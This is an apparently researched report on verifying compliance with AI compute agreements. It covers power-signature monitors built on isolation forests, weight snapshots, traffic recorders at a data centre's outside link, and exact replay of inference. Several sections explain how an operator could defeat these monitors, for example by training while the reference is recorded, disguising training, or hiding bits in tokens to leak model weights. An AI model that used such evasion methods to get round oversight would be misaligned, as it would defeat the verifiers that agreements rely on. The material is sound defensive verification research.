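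Power companies want to remove the swings that the tracker looks for, because repeated swings can set off vibrations in generators and long transmission lines. Choukse and colleagues give 0.1–20 Hz as an example of the range that a utility might restrict, and the tracker's whole search band is inside it. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, includes a section on reducing such oscillations in its guideline *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026).

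Technology for smoothing power is already in use. At the Meta site, Ardestani and colleagues added software that keeps the chips busy when their power would otherwise dip. They report that it completely removed the training pulses from a large cluster's power and reduced performance by less than 3%. NVIDIA has built controls into its GB200 chips that limit how fast power can change and how low it can fall. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype that smooths power with a battery in the rack and requires no changes to the training software.

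Kimpson and colleagues simulated only partial smoothing. Filtering out half of the variation near the cadence barely changed detection, but filtering out 90% or more near the middle of the band reduced it to 45–63%. They accept that a completely flat load would leave a passive meter with nothing to detect. Meta's pulses may have left a trace too weak to disturb the grid but strong enough for a tracker to detect, but testing this would require the site's own readings.

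If a battery smooths the power draw, the verifier can put its meter between the battery and the chips, where the load still varies, or meter the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge at the training cadence. If the batteries are inside the racks, the verifier needs many meters instead of one. Moving the meter doesn't help when software does the smoothing, because the chips themselves then draw nearly constant power. The verifier would need a much faster probe at each chip, or evidence other than power.

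## Can a verifier check that chips run only the declared work?

A verifier with a probe at each chip can record the chip's signals while the operator runs permitted work, then raise an alarm whenever later signals depart from those recordings. Kimpson calls this a signature check, and it needs no examples of training. In his experiment on one chip, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training that he scored. When he left some of the permitted work out of the recordings, one version of the check raised no alarms at all, so it missed all 188.

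### Why compare with permitted work?

The idea predates AI governance. *A Survey of Cyber Security Countermeasures Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2018) describes ConFirm, a system that looks for malicious changes to firmware, the software built into a device. Before deployment, someone runs the valid code and records the values of the processor's counters at chosen points. Different values later suggest that other code is running. This works because firmware executes the same code every time, so the counters hardly vary, whereas AI chips do more varied work.

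Scher and Thiergart proposed a version for AI agreements because they doubted that a classifier trained on the verifier's own chips would work on a rival's. The rival may use different models, software or even chips, and it can also change how it trains. In their hypothetical example, training uses 40% of a chip's peak speed and inference uses 20%. Slowing training to 20% to match inference would take twice as long or twice as many chips, which a state might well accept.

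Their proposal gives an inspector temporary access to the operator's code:

1. The operator runs its most common permitted workloads while the inspector reads the code and confirms that the chips are running it.
2. The inspector records power, network traffic or other outside signals for each workload.
3. The inspector gives up the access to the code and monitors only the signals.
4. If the signals depart from the recordings, or the operator's workloads change a lot, the inspector reviews the code again.

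A recorded workload could be as specific as inference on the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, with 8-bit numbers, on 128 H100s. Hidden training would then have to look like that particular job, which is harder than looking like inference in general. Scher and Thiergart think this could plausibly work even against a capable state. They base this partly on studies that recognised supercomputer workloads from their power use, but nobody in those studies was trying to disguise a workload.

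The inspector doesn't need to see everything the model does. Scher and Thiergart expect the signals to depend little on what users ask, so an inspector could record them while the model answers questions about sport, then use the same recordings to check its work on national security. The inspector would still learn much about the code, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site with limited contact with home. If AI is advancing quickly, the secrets may be out of date within months or a couple of years.

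### Whose chips should make the recordings?

In Scher and Thiergart's version, the recordings come from the operator's own chips, so they match the hardware the verifier will monitor. But the operator controls those chips and could run something else during the recording.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier run the declared workload on similar chips in its own secure cluster, or that the operator calculate the expected signal from a model of the workload. Using the verifier's cluster prevents the operator from spoiling the recording. However, a signature recorded on one set of chips must then hold for another and, as with re-execution, the verifier may not trust the maker of the chips it needs.

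A verifier could use the signatures to account for compute, counting a chip-hour as explained if its signal matches a workload confirmed by other means, such as re-execution. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might finish the declared work in fewer chip-hours while keeping its signature the same. The verifier would then attribute too much chip time to the declared work. They recommend testing whether such attacks are practical.

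### How the check scores new work

Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tested a signature check with sensors outside the chip, so he ran one. He put a current probe on the power supply of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of work in 62 runs, at about 200,000 readings per second. All the AI work used a language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling. He also recorded undisguised training, training disguised in five ways, and work unrelated to AI.

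The software cut the recordings into five-second windows and calculated 25 features for each, adapted from those of Gargiulo and Kulp. Kimpson then needed a one-class model, which learns from a single kind of example and measures how unusual new data is, and chose an isolation forest. *Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) introduced this method, which finds unusual data by separating it from the rest.

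Suppose five windows have the values 10, 11, 12, 13 and 50 for one feature, and the software cuts at a random point between 10 and 50. This first cut has a 37-in-40 chance of falling above 13, which would separate the 50 from the others. Separating the 11 takes at least two cuts, one on each side.

Kimpson's forest has 500 trees. Each tree makes random cuts on randomly chosen features to divide up a sample of the declared windows. A new window then passes through the same cuts. If it resembles the declared work, it ends up in a crowded region that took many cuts to divide. If it doesn't, it usually reaches a nearly empty region after a few cuts. The standard formula turns this into a score:

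score = 2^(−d / c)

Here d is the average number of cuts the window passes through, and c is the average number needed to separate a point in a random tree of the same size. With the default settings of the software Kimpson used, c is about 10.2. A window that takes 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that takes 6.9 scores about 0.63. A higher score means the window is less like the declared work.

The verifier also has to decide how high a score is suspicious. Kimpson used separate recordings of declared work from another day, called the threshold set, and put the threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores:

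flag a window if its score > τ, where τ = 95th percentile of the threshold set

Of the 340 windows in the threshold set, 17 scored above the τ of 0.629, so the verifier accepts flagging about 5% of windows like these. The reference consists of the threshold set and the windows used to train the forest.

For continuous monitoring, Kimpson started a new five-second window every second and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows were flagged. The alarm ended after five unflagged windows in a row.

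### Results on one H200

When the forest included all the declared work, the check flagged every window of undisguised training and at least 99.9% of training windows under each of the five disguises. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle windows.

The test day also included 192 short episodes of training hidden within declared inference, lasting from 5.1 seconds to four minutes. Kimpson excluded four that the recording had cut short, and the monitor detected the other 188. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, and in the rest a new alarm started after a median of 3.0 seconds. All the episodes used the same disguise, so the continuous test provides little evidence about the other four disguises.

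The monitor still caught all 188 episodes when Kimpson moved the threshold anywhere from the 90th to the 99th percentile, or changed the alarm rule to two windows out of three or five out of five. None of these settings caused more than four false alarms on idle.

The false-alarm rate is much less certain. With the original settings, the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and ran inference for only 28 minutes. The monitor raised no false alarms during inference, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour. At that rate, the 1,000-chip cluster would produce about 150,000 false alarms a day. The real number may be far lower, but to show that it is below one a day, the verifier would need about 72,000 chip-hours of inference without a false alarm, which the cluster could supply in three days.

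The margin between permitted and prohibited work was also thin. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while hidden training, undisguised training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The ranges overlapped only because the first window of each decode run scored unusually high. The lowest score in the hidden run that most resembled declared work was 0.658. When Kimpson resampled the threshold recordings to see how far chance could move τ, τ rose as high as 0.641, only 0.017 below that score.

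A classifier trained on labelled recordings of the same declared work on the same chip did nearly as well. Another classifier, trained on different recordings from that chip, detected only 0.6% of the hidden run that most resembled declared work. The recordings differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that access to the operator's actual workloads matters more than the choice of algorithm.

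### Loud and silent failures

A mistake in the reference can cause constant false alarms, which Kimpson calls a loud failure, or hide training without any sign, which he calls a silent failure. The same omission can cause either failure.

Suppose that an operator declares decode and idle. Decode scores are spread evenly between 0.40 and 0.50, and hidden training scores 0.70. If the forest has learned from idle recordings, idle scores between 0.45 and 0.60. If it hasn't, idle looks very strange and scores between 0.75 and 0.80. These invented numbers show what happens when somebody forgets to include idle:

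| Where the idle recordings are | Threshold | Idle | Hidden training |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the forest and the threshold set | 0.585 | Rarely flagged | Flagged |
| In neither (loud failure) | 0.495 | Always flagged | Flagged |
| In the threshold set only (silent failure) | 0.795 | Rarely flagged | Missed |

In the loud case, alarms during idle periods soon show the verifier that something is wrong. In the silent case, high idle scores make up half the threshold set and raise its 95th percentile to 0.795. Training scores 0.70, which is below that threshold, so the monitor looks as quiet to the verifier as it does in the first row.

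Both failures happened on the H200. Kimpson first fitted a forest and set its threshold using only decode data. The monitor detected the hidden training but was also in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. He then added idle data to the threshold set, which raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786. With that threshold, the monitor raised no alarms on declared work but missed all 188 episodes of hidden training.

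The raised threshold also hid a second mistake, the failure to train the forest on prefill. The forest flagged every prefill window at the lower threshold but none at the higher one, so the verifier would no longer have noticed that prefill was missing from the training data.

A positive control can show when a monitor raises few alarms because it fails to detect training. When Kimpson gave the monitors recordings of undisguised training, the working one flagged 100% of the windows and the faulty one flagged 0.17%.

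### What makes a reference trustworthy?

An operator could also deliberately spoil the reference by training while the verifier records. Kimpson simulated this by adding windows of training to the recordings. Once training made up about 5% of the threshold set, detection of the hidden run that most resembled declared work fell to zero. This happens because the threshold is set at the 95th percentile, so when the top 5% of scores come from training, the threshold rises to the level of those scores. If a verifier used the 99th percentile to get fewer false alarms, 1% would be enough.

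Model training in the windows that the forest learns from weakens the monitor in a different way, because the forest then treats such training as normal. When 7% of those windows contained full fine-tuning, the monitor flagged none of a separate full fine-tuning run, but it still flagged all of a run that used a lighter form of fine-tuning.

The verifier therefore has to witness the recording and be sure that the chip runs nothing else. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that inspectors may find it hard to know whether the code they are reading is the code that is running. Wiping the chip's memory beforehand would help. Kimpson avoided the problem because all the runs were his own. Nuclear warhead inspectors have a similar difficulty when they compare weapons with a template, because they first have to establish that the template is a real warhead.

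Recordings from one day are not enough to build a reference. In a rough check, Kimpson built references from about four minutes of a single decode run, and on average they flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of decode from other days. His main reference, which covered several days, flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows, each the first in its run. Idle was less stable, with 9% of windows flagged on one day and 0.1% on the day before. He recorded decode on only four days, so longer periods are untested.

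Time of day may matter too. Baker and colleagues mention that Meta's chips varied in speed by 1–2% over the day while training Llama 3. A verifier should probably record in the afternoon as well as at night.

The reference also has to include every declared workload. When Kimpson left prefill out of both parts, the monitor flagged all of it. When he included prefill in the forest, the monitor flagged 1 of 170 windows, though he had trained the forest on those same windows. A single forest could accept decode, prefill and idle together, so the verifier doesn't need a separate detector for each.

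The number of recordings a real data centre would need is still unknown. Scher and Thiergart expect most chips to run a fairly small number of popular models, which would keep the number of recordings low. But they don't know whether a model has the same signature on 16 chips as on 128. Kimpson didn't test how the reference grows as the operator declares more work.

A positive control has to resemble permitted work at least as closely as the hidden training that the verifier wants to catch. When training made up 5% of the threshold set, the monitor missed the hidden run that most resembled declared work but still flagged more than 99.6% of undisguised training. A verifier that tested it only with undisguised training would have concluded that it worked. The verifier therefore needs examples of disguised training to test the monitor, even though the forest does not require them. This brings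 back some of the guesswork that the signature check was supposed to avoid.

### How much access does this take?

To create the reference, the verifier needs access to the chip and, in Scher and Thiergart's proposal, to the code. The probe can then run continuously without giving the chip any tasks. Kimpson's reference used about 85 minutes of recordings, spread over several days. If each chip in the 1,000-chip cluster needed its own reference, recording them all would take about 0.2% of the month's chip-hours. Kimpson tested only one chip, so nobody yet knows whether identical chips could share a reference.

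The machine time is a small burden compared with the access to code. Scher and Thiergart expect the inspector to need that access again for every new type of workload with its own signature. An operator that replaces its main model every few months would have to give the inspector access again each time, as would one that makes large changes to its serving software.

The operator can know the date of this access in advance and even help arrange it, because a positive control, unlike a surprise visit, tests the monitor. But the verifier must choose the task and confirm that the chip runs it. Otherwise the operator could run a task that is easier to detect, which would make the monitor look more sensitive than it is.

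Some controls need no further access. Kimpson's controls were stored recordings of training, which he ran through the monitor's software. A verifier could make such recordings at the start and score them again whenever it changes the reference or the threshold. Rescoring them would have exposed the silent failure on the H200. It wouldn't reveal a faulty probe or a gradual change in the chip's signals, so the verifier still needs to run an occasional control on the live chip. If the operator later refuses these live controls, the verifier has no good way to tell whether a monitor that raises no alarms is working.

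### What does an alarm mean?

An alarm means only that the chip did something that doesn't match the reference, which doesn't show that it was training a model. In Kimpson's test, the monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time that the chip ran undeclared non-AI work. The scores for this work and for training both fell between 0.66 and 0.71, so they didn't distinguish the two. The check also flagged every window of a run that carried out the steps of training but discarded every update, and so produced no model.

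Whether such an alarm is useful depends on the agreement. If the operator has promised to declare everything, undeclared scientific computing is a breach, or at least something it has to explain. An alarm can then start an inquiry, much as an anomaly does under nuclear safeguards. If the rules restrict only large training runs, the operator can legitimately start new kinds of work every day, and most alarms will be about work that doesn't concern the verifier.

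Permitted training is a more serious problem. If the operator declares fine-tuning that the rules allow, the verifier has to include it in the reference or face constant alarms. But once the forest had learned from enough full fine-tuning runs, it stopped flagging others of the same kind. The check therefore suits chips reserved for inference much better than chips that do both inference and training. On mixed chips, the verifier would need to know how much training took place, and a match with the reference doesn't show that.

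### From one small model to a data centre

Kimpson tested simpler inference than a commercial service runs. The model had 168 million weights and fit easily on one chip, whereas the largest models run on many chips at once, and the power those chips use varies with the number of users and the length of their prompts. Honest inference on a commercial service might therefore produce a wider range of signals, all of which the reference would have to accept. The margin of 0.017 leaves little room to widen the reference.

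None of the five disguises adapted to the detector, and the recordings left out the disguise that had most reduced detection in the earlier classifier experiments. So the 99.9% is not evidence that a signature check would succeed where those classifiers struggled. Kimpson measured detection of the five disguises on recordings from the development period. Only the false-alarm rates and the continuous monitoring results come from the later test day.

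Some of the signal may have come from the equipment. The digitiser had no filter to remove frequencies too high for it to record properly, and these can show up as false low-frequency signals. This hardly affected recordings of training, but in idle recordings the false signal could have been up to 13 times as strong as the real one. Idle recordings largely determined the threshold τ, so a different digitiser might have produced a different value. The probe also missed the current that the chip draws through its slot on the circuit board.

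Nobody has yet tried the check on a cluster, where one probe might have to cover several chips. A large hidden run would also have to send data between those chips, and a current probe doesn't record what they send.

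## Can network traffic and snapshots be recorded now and checked later?

A verifier that can't schedule its own inspections can still choose which parts of an operator's records to check, provided that the operator must commit to those records before learning which parts will be checked. The records can contain the weights in a chip's memory or the data that enters and leaves the building. A few thousand random checks will probably catch an operator that misreports one record in a thousand. However, the traffic recorders exist only as designs, and traffic into and out of the building is weak evidence about work whose results stay inside.

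### Fixing the record first

The operator commits to a record by giving the verifier a hash of it and keeping the record itself. The hash, called a commitment, doesn't reveal the content, but even a small change to the content produces a different hash. If the verifier later asks for the record, the operator has to produce the original, because nobody can practically find a different record with the same hash.

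Recording now and checking later removes much of the disadvantage of not controlling when inspections happen. Twelve random visits a year have only a 21% chance of coinciding with a prohibited run that lasts seven days. If the operator instead commits to records of the whole year, that week makes up about 1.9% of them, and 300 randomly chosen records will include at least one from it 99.7% of the time. This works even if the operator knows the date of the check, because it can no longer change what it recorded that week. But the check can detect the prohibited run only if the run leaves something false or unexplained in the records, and the designs differ most in how well they ensure this.

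### Weight snapshots

The scheme that Shavit proposed in 2023, an early version of this idea for training, has five steps:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the operator's storage.
2. The firmware hashes the copy. It stores the hash where only firmware can write, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
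3. The operator keeps a transcript of each training run, with the settings, the training data in order, and copies of the full weights at intervals.
4. The verifier picks chips at random. An inspector checks their serial numbers, reads the hashes and looks for signs of tampering.
5. The operator supplies the transcript behind each hash, and the verifier reruns short stretches of it.

Snapshots have to be taken at random times because an operator that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one. The inspection itself can be announced in advance. The operator could even send the chosen chips to a neutral site, which may suit a state that doesn't want foreign inspectors in its data centres.

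A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so a snapshot of one chip contains only a fragment of the weights. Even a fragment has millions or billions of values, and the training settings and data determine them almost completely. Shavit therefore thinks it plausible, though unproven, that an operator would struggle to invent a different training run that ends in the same fragment.

Rerunning the whole transcript would cost as much as the original training. Shavit borrows a cheaper method called proof of learning, in which the verifier picks two saved copies of the weights that are a known number of steps apart. It starts from the earlier copy, repeats the training steps on the recorded data, and accepts the transcript if

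distance between the rerun weights and the later copy < ε

where ε is a small allowance for hardware noise. If the verifier reruns ten stretches of 100 steps from a run of 100,000 steps, it repeats only 1% of the training.

By the time Shavit wrote, other researchers had already fooled the original version of this method. His problem is also harder, because the operator knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than on the training itself. As one defence, the operator can commit to the data and settings before the run starts, when nobody knows what weights the snapshots will contain. This doesn't readily extend to online reinforcement learning, where the model's own actions produce the training data during the run. Shavit left finding a secure and efficient method as an open problem.

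If the method works, the verifier needs few inspections. Suppose 314 chips in the 1,000-chip cluster spend a year on a prohibited run, and each saves a snapshot every ten days on average. Each of these chips has a 95% chance of saving at least one snapshot in a given 30-day period, so a randomly chosen chip from the cluster provides evidence with probability 0.314 × 0.95, or about 0.30. If the verifier inspects seven chips over the year, the chance that none provides evidence is about 0.70⁷, or 8%.

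At full speed, 314 H100s do about 10²⁵ operations in a year. Shavit's calculation applies only to a run that does another 10²⁵ operations after reaching the limit, because a snapshot taken before that point doesn't show a violation. For ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimates 232,000 inspections a year. That would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

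More recent designs for rival states put the recorder outside the chip. Shavit's version needs firmware that the operator can't replace, and he notes that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. As with signed telemetry, a state would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Cankaya, in his system overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends that researchers largely give up on building AI chips that two rival states can both trust. He notes that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

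### Recording the traffic at the outside link

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a recorder for everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world. It assumes that the cluster mainly answers customers' requests, and works as follows:

1. **Capture.** Traffic usually reaches the data centre encrypted, and a gateway decrypts it. The recorder sits just behind the gateway, where it can capture readable requests. Answers pass through it on the way out.
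2. **Cleaning.** The recorder overwrites the parts of each packet's header that the sender can choose freely, and sends packets on at fixed times. This limits secret signalling through the headers or the timing.
3. **Hashing.** It hashes the contents of a group of packets and sends only the hash to the verifier.
4. **Cross-checking.** An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of whatever the verifier receives. The operator computes the same hash from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that nothing else went out.
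5. **Storage.** The operator keeps the traffic and the verifier keeps the hashes.
6. **Challenge.** Later, the verifier picks a hash. The operator sends the requests and answers behind it to a secure facility, which reruns the model and checks that the result gives the same hash.

Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. The simplest optical splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that light from one also enters the other. It contains no processor, and Cankaya expects that both sides can inspect it under a microscope. The operator controls a device that re-times the hashes, so the verifier's equipment can't leak secrets through their timing. The verifier uses a second splitter to check whether that device has altered anything. To generate the random numbers for cleaning the headers, each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two,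 so neither side can control the result.

Engineers call a tap "active" if it receives traffic and resends it, and "passive" if it only copies the light. These terms describe the wiring, not who decides when to inspect. Both kinds of tap run continuously, and neither gives the chips a task.

The packets covered by one hash can come from more than one answer. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets of one token each, and the model produces an answer of 120 tokens followed by one of 70. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the operator needs the records of both answers to reproduce the hash.

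Hashing only a few tokens at a time could expose the operator's secrets. Nobody can calculate the text from a hash, but the verifier could hash likely texts and look for a match. If each hash covered one token, the verifier would need to try only about 200,000 possibilities. A specialised chip might guess even six or seven tokens of ordinary text within about a month. The designers therefore recommend sending at least ten tokens together or hashing many packets at once, with 100 packets per hash being enough to eliminate the problem.

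### How many records does the verifier need to check?

The formula for random visits also works for records. If a fraction p of them is false and the verifier checks k at random, the chance that it finds at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, the chance that every check misses is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%. The verifier therefore detects the misreporting with 96% probability. The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,200 checks are enough whether the cluster produced a million records or a trillion. Cankaya gives the chances for other sample sizes:

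| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | over 99.9% |

However, the same percentage of false records can hide more computation in a larger data centre. If records correspond evenly to computation, 0.1% of the work is one chip's output in the 1,000-chip cluster but 100 chips' output in a 100,000-chip cluster. The verifier would need about 320,000 checks to find one chip's worth of false records in the larger cluster with the same probability.

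The checks themselves need not take long. If each of the 3,200 records contains 1,000 tokens, the total is 3.2 million. One chip could generate them in about 27 minutes at 2,000 tokens per second, the rate that *Fingerprinting* assumes for a Hopper-generation chip.

The formula also assumes that each check gives the right answer, and random sampling is useful only if re-execution almost never rejects honest work. If the comparison wrongly rejected 1% of honest records, a verifier checking 3,200 records would expect about 32 false alarms and only three false records, and it couldn't tell them apart without further investigation.

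### Why a rerun can give a different answer

The first obstacle is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 − 1,000) + 0.4 gives 0.4, but 1,000 + (−1,000 + 0.4) gives 0 because −999.6 rounds to −1,000.

A chip adds up many products to get each value in a model's output. It processes several requests together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that software uses different orders of addition for different batch sizes to maximize speed. On a busy server, the batch size depends on how many customers are waiting. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times. The model always output the token with the highest probability, yet it produced 80 different answers.

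Karvonen and colleagues' check tolerates these differences. A model gives every possible token a score, and the server adds random noise before picking the highest total. If the operator and verifier share the seed that generated the noise, the verifier can reproduce it exactly. The verifier then feeds the operator's entire answer through its own copy of the model and calculates, for each token,

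divergence = highest total − total of the operator's token

If the verifier's highest total is 8.21 and the operator's token has a total of 8.20, the divergence is 0.01, which could easily come from rounding. A token with a total of 5.00 has a divergence of 3.21, which is probably too large to come from rounding. Feeding in the operator's answer also prevents one differing token from changing all the tokens after it. This is often three to five times faster than generating the answer again, because the chip can process all the tokens in parallel.

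Over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they differed there were usually only two or three candidates. The average divergence over 300 tokens almost perfectly separated honest output from the output of a model whose weights were compressed to four bits each. If the operator also supplied a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values, two tokens were enough. Smaller changes were harder to detect when honest servers used different chips. For one Qwen model on a mixture of A100s and H200s, it was hard to detect a slight change in how much randomness the server added.

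The tolerance that protects an honest operator also leaves room for hidden messages. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses a result from Rinberg and colleagues to estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At that rate, a 200,000-chip cluster generating 2,000 tokens per second on each chip could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. The 1,000-chip cluster would need about 15 months. Both figures are worst cases, which assume that every chip is fully occupied and the operator controls all the answers.

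### Can the verifier demand an exact match?

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) argues that most of this apparent randomness is predictable. He ran widely used inference software on various NVIDIA chips and got results identical to the last bit when he fixed the chip model, the software versions, the number format, the batch size, and the way the model was split across chips. Two A100s from different cloud providers gave the same values. The only truly random results came from a few routines for compressed models, which add the parts of a sum in an unpredictable order.

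This is compatible with the 80 different answers, because the earlier experiment didn't fix the batch size. Most of the other conditions stay the same while a service runs unchanged. An operator that avoids the random routines would therefore have to log little more than the batch size, which is one whole number per pass through the model.

Recording only the size of the batch may sometimes not be enough. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, and found that in one 8-bit format a result changed by up to 0.03 depending on which other inputs were in the batch. Karvonen and colleagues describe a similar dependence in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights and may limit how many tokens each part can process. Cankaya never saw the content of neighbouring requests affect a result, but an operator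 that uses such an 8-bit format might have to record the entire batch.

| What differs between the two runs | Measured difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing on Cankaya's list of conditions | None |
| Batch size, with 32-bit numbers (*Signed but Steerable*) | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Batch size, with 16-bit numbers (*Signed but Steerable*) | About 10⁻⁴ |
| Other inputs in the batch, with 8-bit numbers (*Signed but Steerable*) | Up to 0.03 |
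| Major update to the calculation software (Cankaya) | 1–5% of the model's internal values |

The first four rows concern differences in individual values, while the last compares the overall size of the change with the size of the original.

An exact match also seems to require the operator's model of chip, which a rival state may not trust, but two approaches could remove that requirement. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four NVIDIA chips, including the A100 and H100, on an ordinary processor. It predicted every bit of a full pass through a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, but it is a proof of concept that he hasn't optimised for speed. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) instead restricts the arithmetic so that different types of chip give identical results, which requires the operator to change its software.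 An earlier set of routines that removed only the effect of batch size made matrix multiplication about 20% slower, although the Chinese company DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for its own version.

Exact replay will probably take longer than the 27 minutes calculated above. The verifier has to reproduce the original batch size and may have to generate the answer token by token, because processing it all at once can produce different rounding. A slow check is still practical if the verifier samples only one record in millions.

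All of these measurements concern inference. Shavit expected two repetitions of the same training run to drift apart gradually, so his test includes an allowance, ε. A verifier that wants to rerun declared training still has to decide how much drift to accept, which the inference measurements don't establish.

### An audit room inside the data centre

Replay also requires a place where the verifier can check secret data without seeing it. Cankaya's system overview uses a small cluster inside the operator's building, with no uncontrolled connection to the outside. Confidential data never leaves the site, even encrypted. His principle is to "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after".

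The room contains at least three sets of machines from different suppliers: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each set receives the same data, checks it against the hashes and reruns the work. They release a result only if they all agree. To inform the verifier without exposing secrets, the result could be as short as the hashes of any records that broke the rules.

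The AI servers that rerun the work are complicated and hard to secure. Cankaya has a much simpler device send them the inputs but withhold the answer that the operator declared. The device then compares their answer with the declared one, so a compromised server can't copy the expected answer.

A challenge can fail for three reasons, and they differ in seriousness:

- If the operator can't produce the data behind a hash, it has failed the challenge outright.
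- If the rerun gives a different result, the declaration may be false, but the cause could also be a technical fault or a mistake in the logged settings.
- If the sets of machines disagree, no result leaves the room and both sides investigate.

A deliberate fault could leak a single bit to the verifier, so the two sides would agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

According to the overview, an auditor could check more than limits on training. Because the taps capture requests and answers, the auditor could also check whether the operator ran only approved models or used them for something the agreement bans. The audit software can be updated later without new hardware, so an operator that tries to evade detection by today's software has to worry about what better software will find in the same records. Cankaya treats memory pings as an optional addition and would replace the audit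 room with cryptographic proofs if those become practical.

### Work whose results stay in the building

A tap at the outside link is weakest against hidden work that sends nothing out, such as training a model and keeping it inside the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* acknowledges that its device targets the removal of results and doesn't directly prevent the hidden work. This may be enough against a company that needs to sell access to its model through the same link, because the verifier could challenge any of the answers. It is less reassuring against a state that wants a model for secret research and needs only short summaries from it.

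Compute accounting can narrow the gap once the verifier has confirmed a sample of the declared inference. As in the power calculations, the result depends on how efficiently the operator's software runs.

A more direct approach is to tap the links between chips, but this is much harder because training sends far more data over those links than customers send to the building. Cankaya suggests recording fragments of the optical signal at random moments that the operator can't predict. Engineers still have to show that passive splitters work reliably at the signalling speeds of current AI networks. Cankaya reports that Amodo Design, the firm that tested memory wipes, is investigating whether they do.

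The verifier could also limit the traffic instead of reading it. Scher and Thiergart discuss network equipment outside the chips that would cap the bandwidth between groups of chips, so that inference fits under the cap and large-scale training does not. The cap would separate the two because an answer is a short stream of tokens, while chips that train a model together have to exchange a correction for every weight.

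Suppose the verifier divides the 1,000-chip cluster into four pods of 250 chips and caps each pod's outside link at 1 gigabit per second. If every chip generates 2,000 tokens per second and each token takes 200 bytes to send, a pod needs 0.8 gigabits per second, so inference fits under the cap. To train a model with 70 billion weights across the pods, each pod has to send about 140 gigabytes of corrections per step, at two bytes per weight. That takes 19 minutes under the cap, compared with about a second for an ordinary training step.

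The cap doesn't restrict training within a pod. At the earlier rate, 250 chips would reach the European threshold in a little over three years, which may be slow enough, but a pod of several thousand chips would reach it much sooner. Training methods that exchange corrections less often also need less bandwidth. Reinforcement learning is harder to restrict because much of its computation is generating answers, which the cap has to permit. The verifier would need to set the cap for the training methods it expects and lower it if those methods improve, which could slow honest inference.

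The cap suits a verifier who cannot choose when to inspect, because it works continuously and does not require anyone to interpret the traffic. But someone has to confirm that no extra cables connect the pods.

### Storage, site security and unbuilt hardware

Storage is probably the smallest of the practical problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that the operator of 100,000 chips would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. At early 2026 prices, the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. At the same rate, the 1,000-chip cluster would need €225,000 of drives. The traffic estimate is deliberately high, since it assumes no compression and a 200-byte wrapper around every token. The verifier would need 200 petabytes for its hashes if it kept one for every packet, but only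 2 petabytes if each hash covered 100 packets. Training transcripts could be more of a burden, because each saved copy of a large model's weights may take terabytes.

Site security is a bigger problem. All the traffic designs depend on data leaving only through the monitored links, but radio signals and power cables can also carry information. Cankaya thinks limiting these hidden channels to less than a few kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At 1 kilobit per second, a 1-terabyte model would take more than 250 years to send, though a short message would get out almost immediately. The audit room needs stricter protection, because even a few bits of the operator's secrets could matter to a rival.

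A traffic recorder, like a power meter, therefore still needs occasional inspections, and people or sensors on site to watch the cables. If an agreement excluded all of these, the verifier would receive hashes from a device it can't trust.

Inputs are also hard to control. Customers can type anything, so a request may hide instructions or training data that the recorder stores but nobody recognises. *Fingerprinting* places no limit on hidden messages sent into the data centre this way. Rewriting each request while preserving its meaning might remove some of them but could also make the service worse, and the designers leave it to future work.

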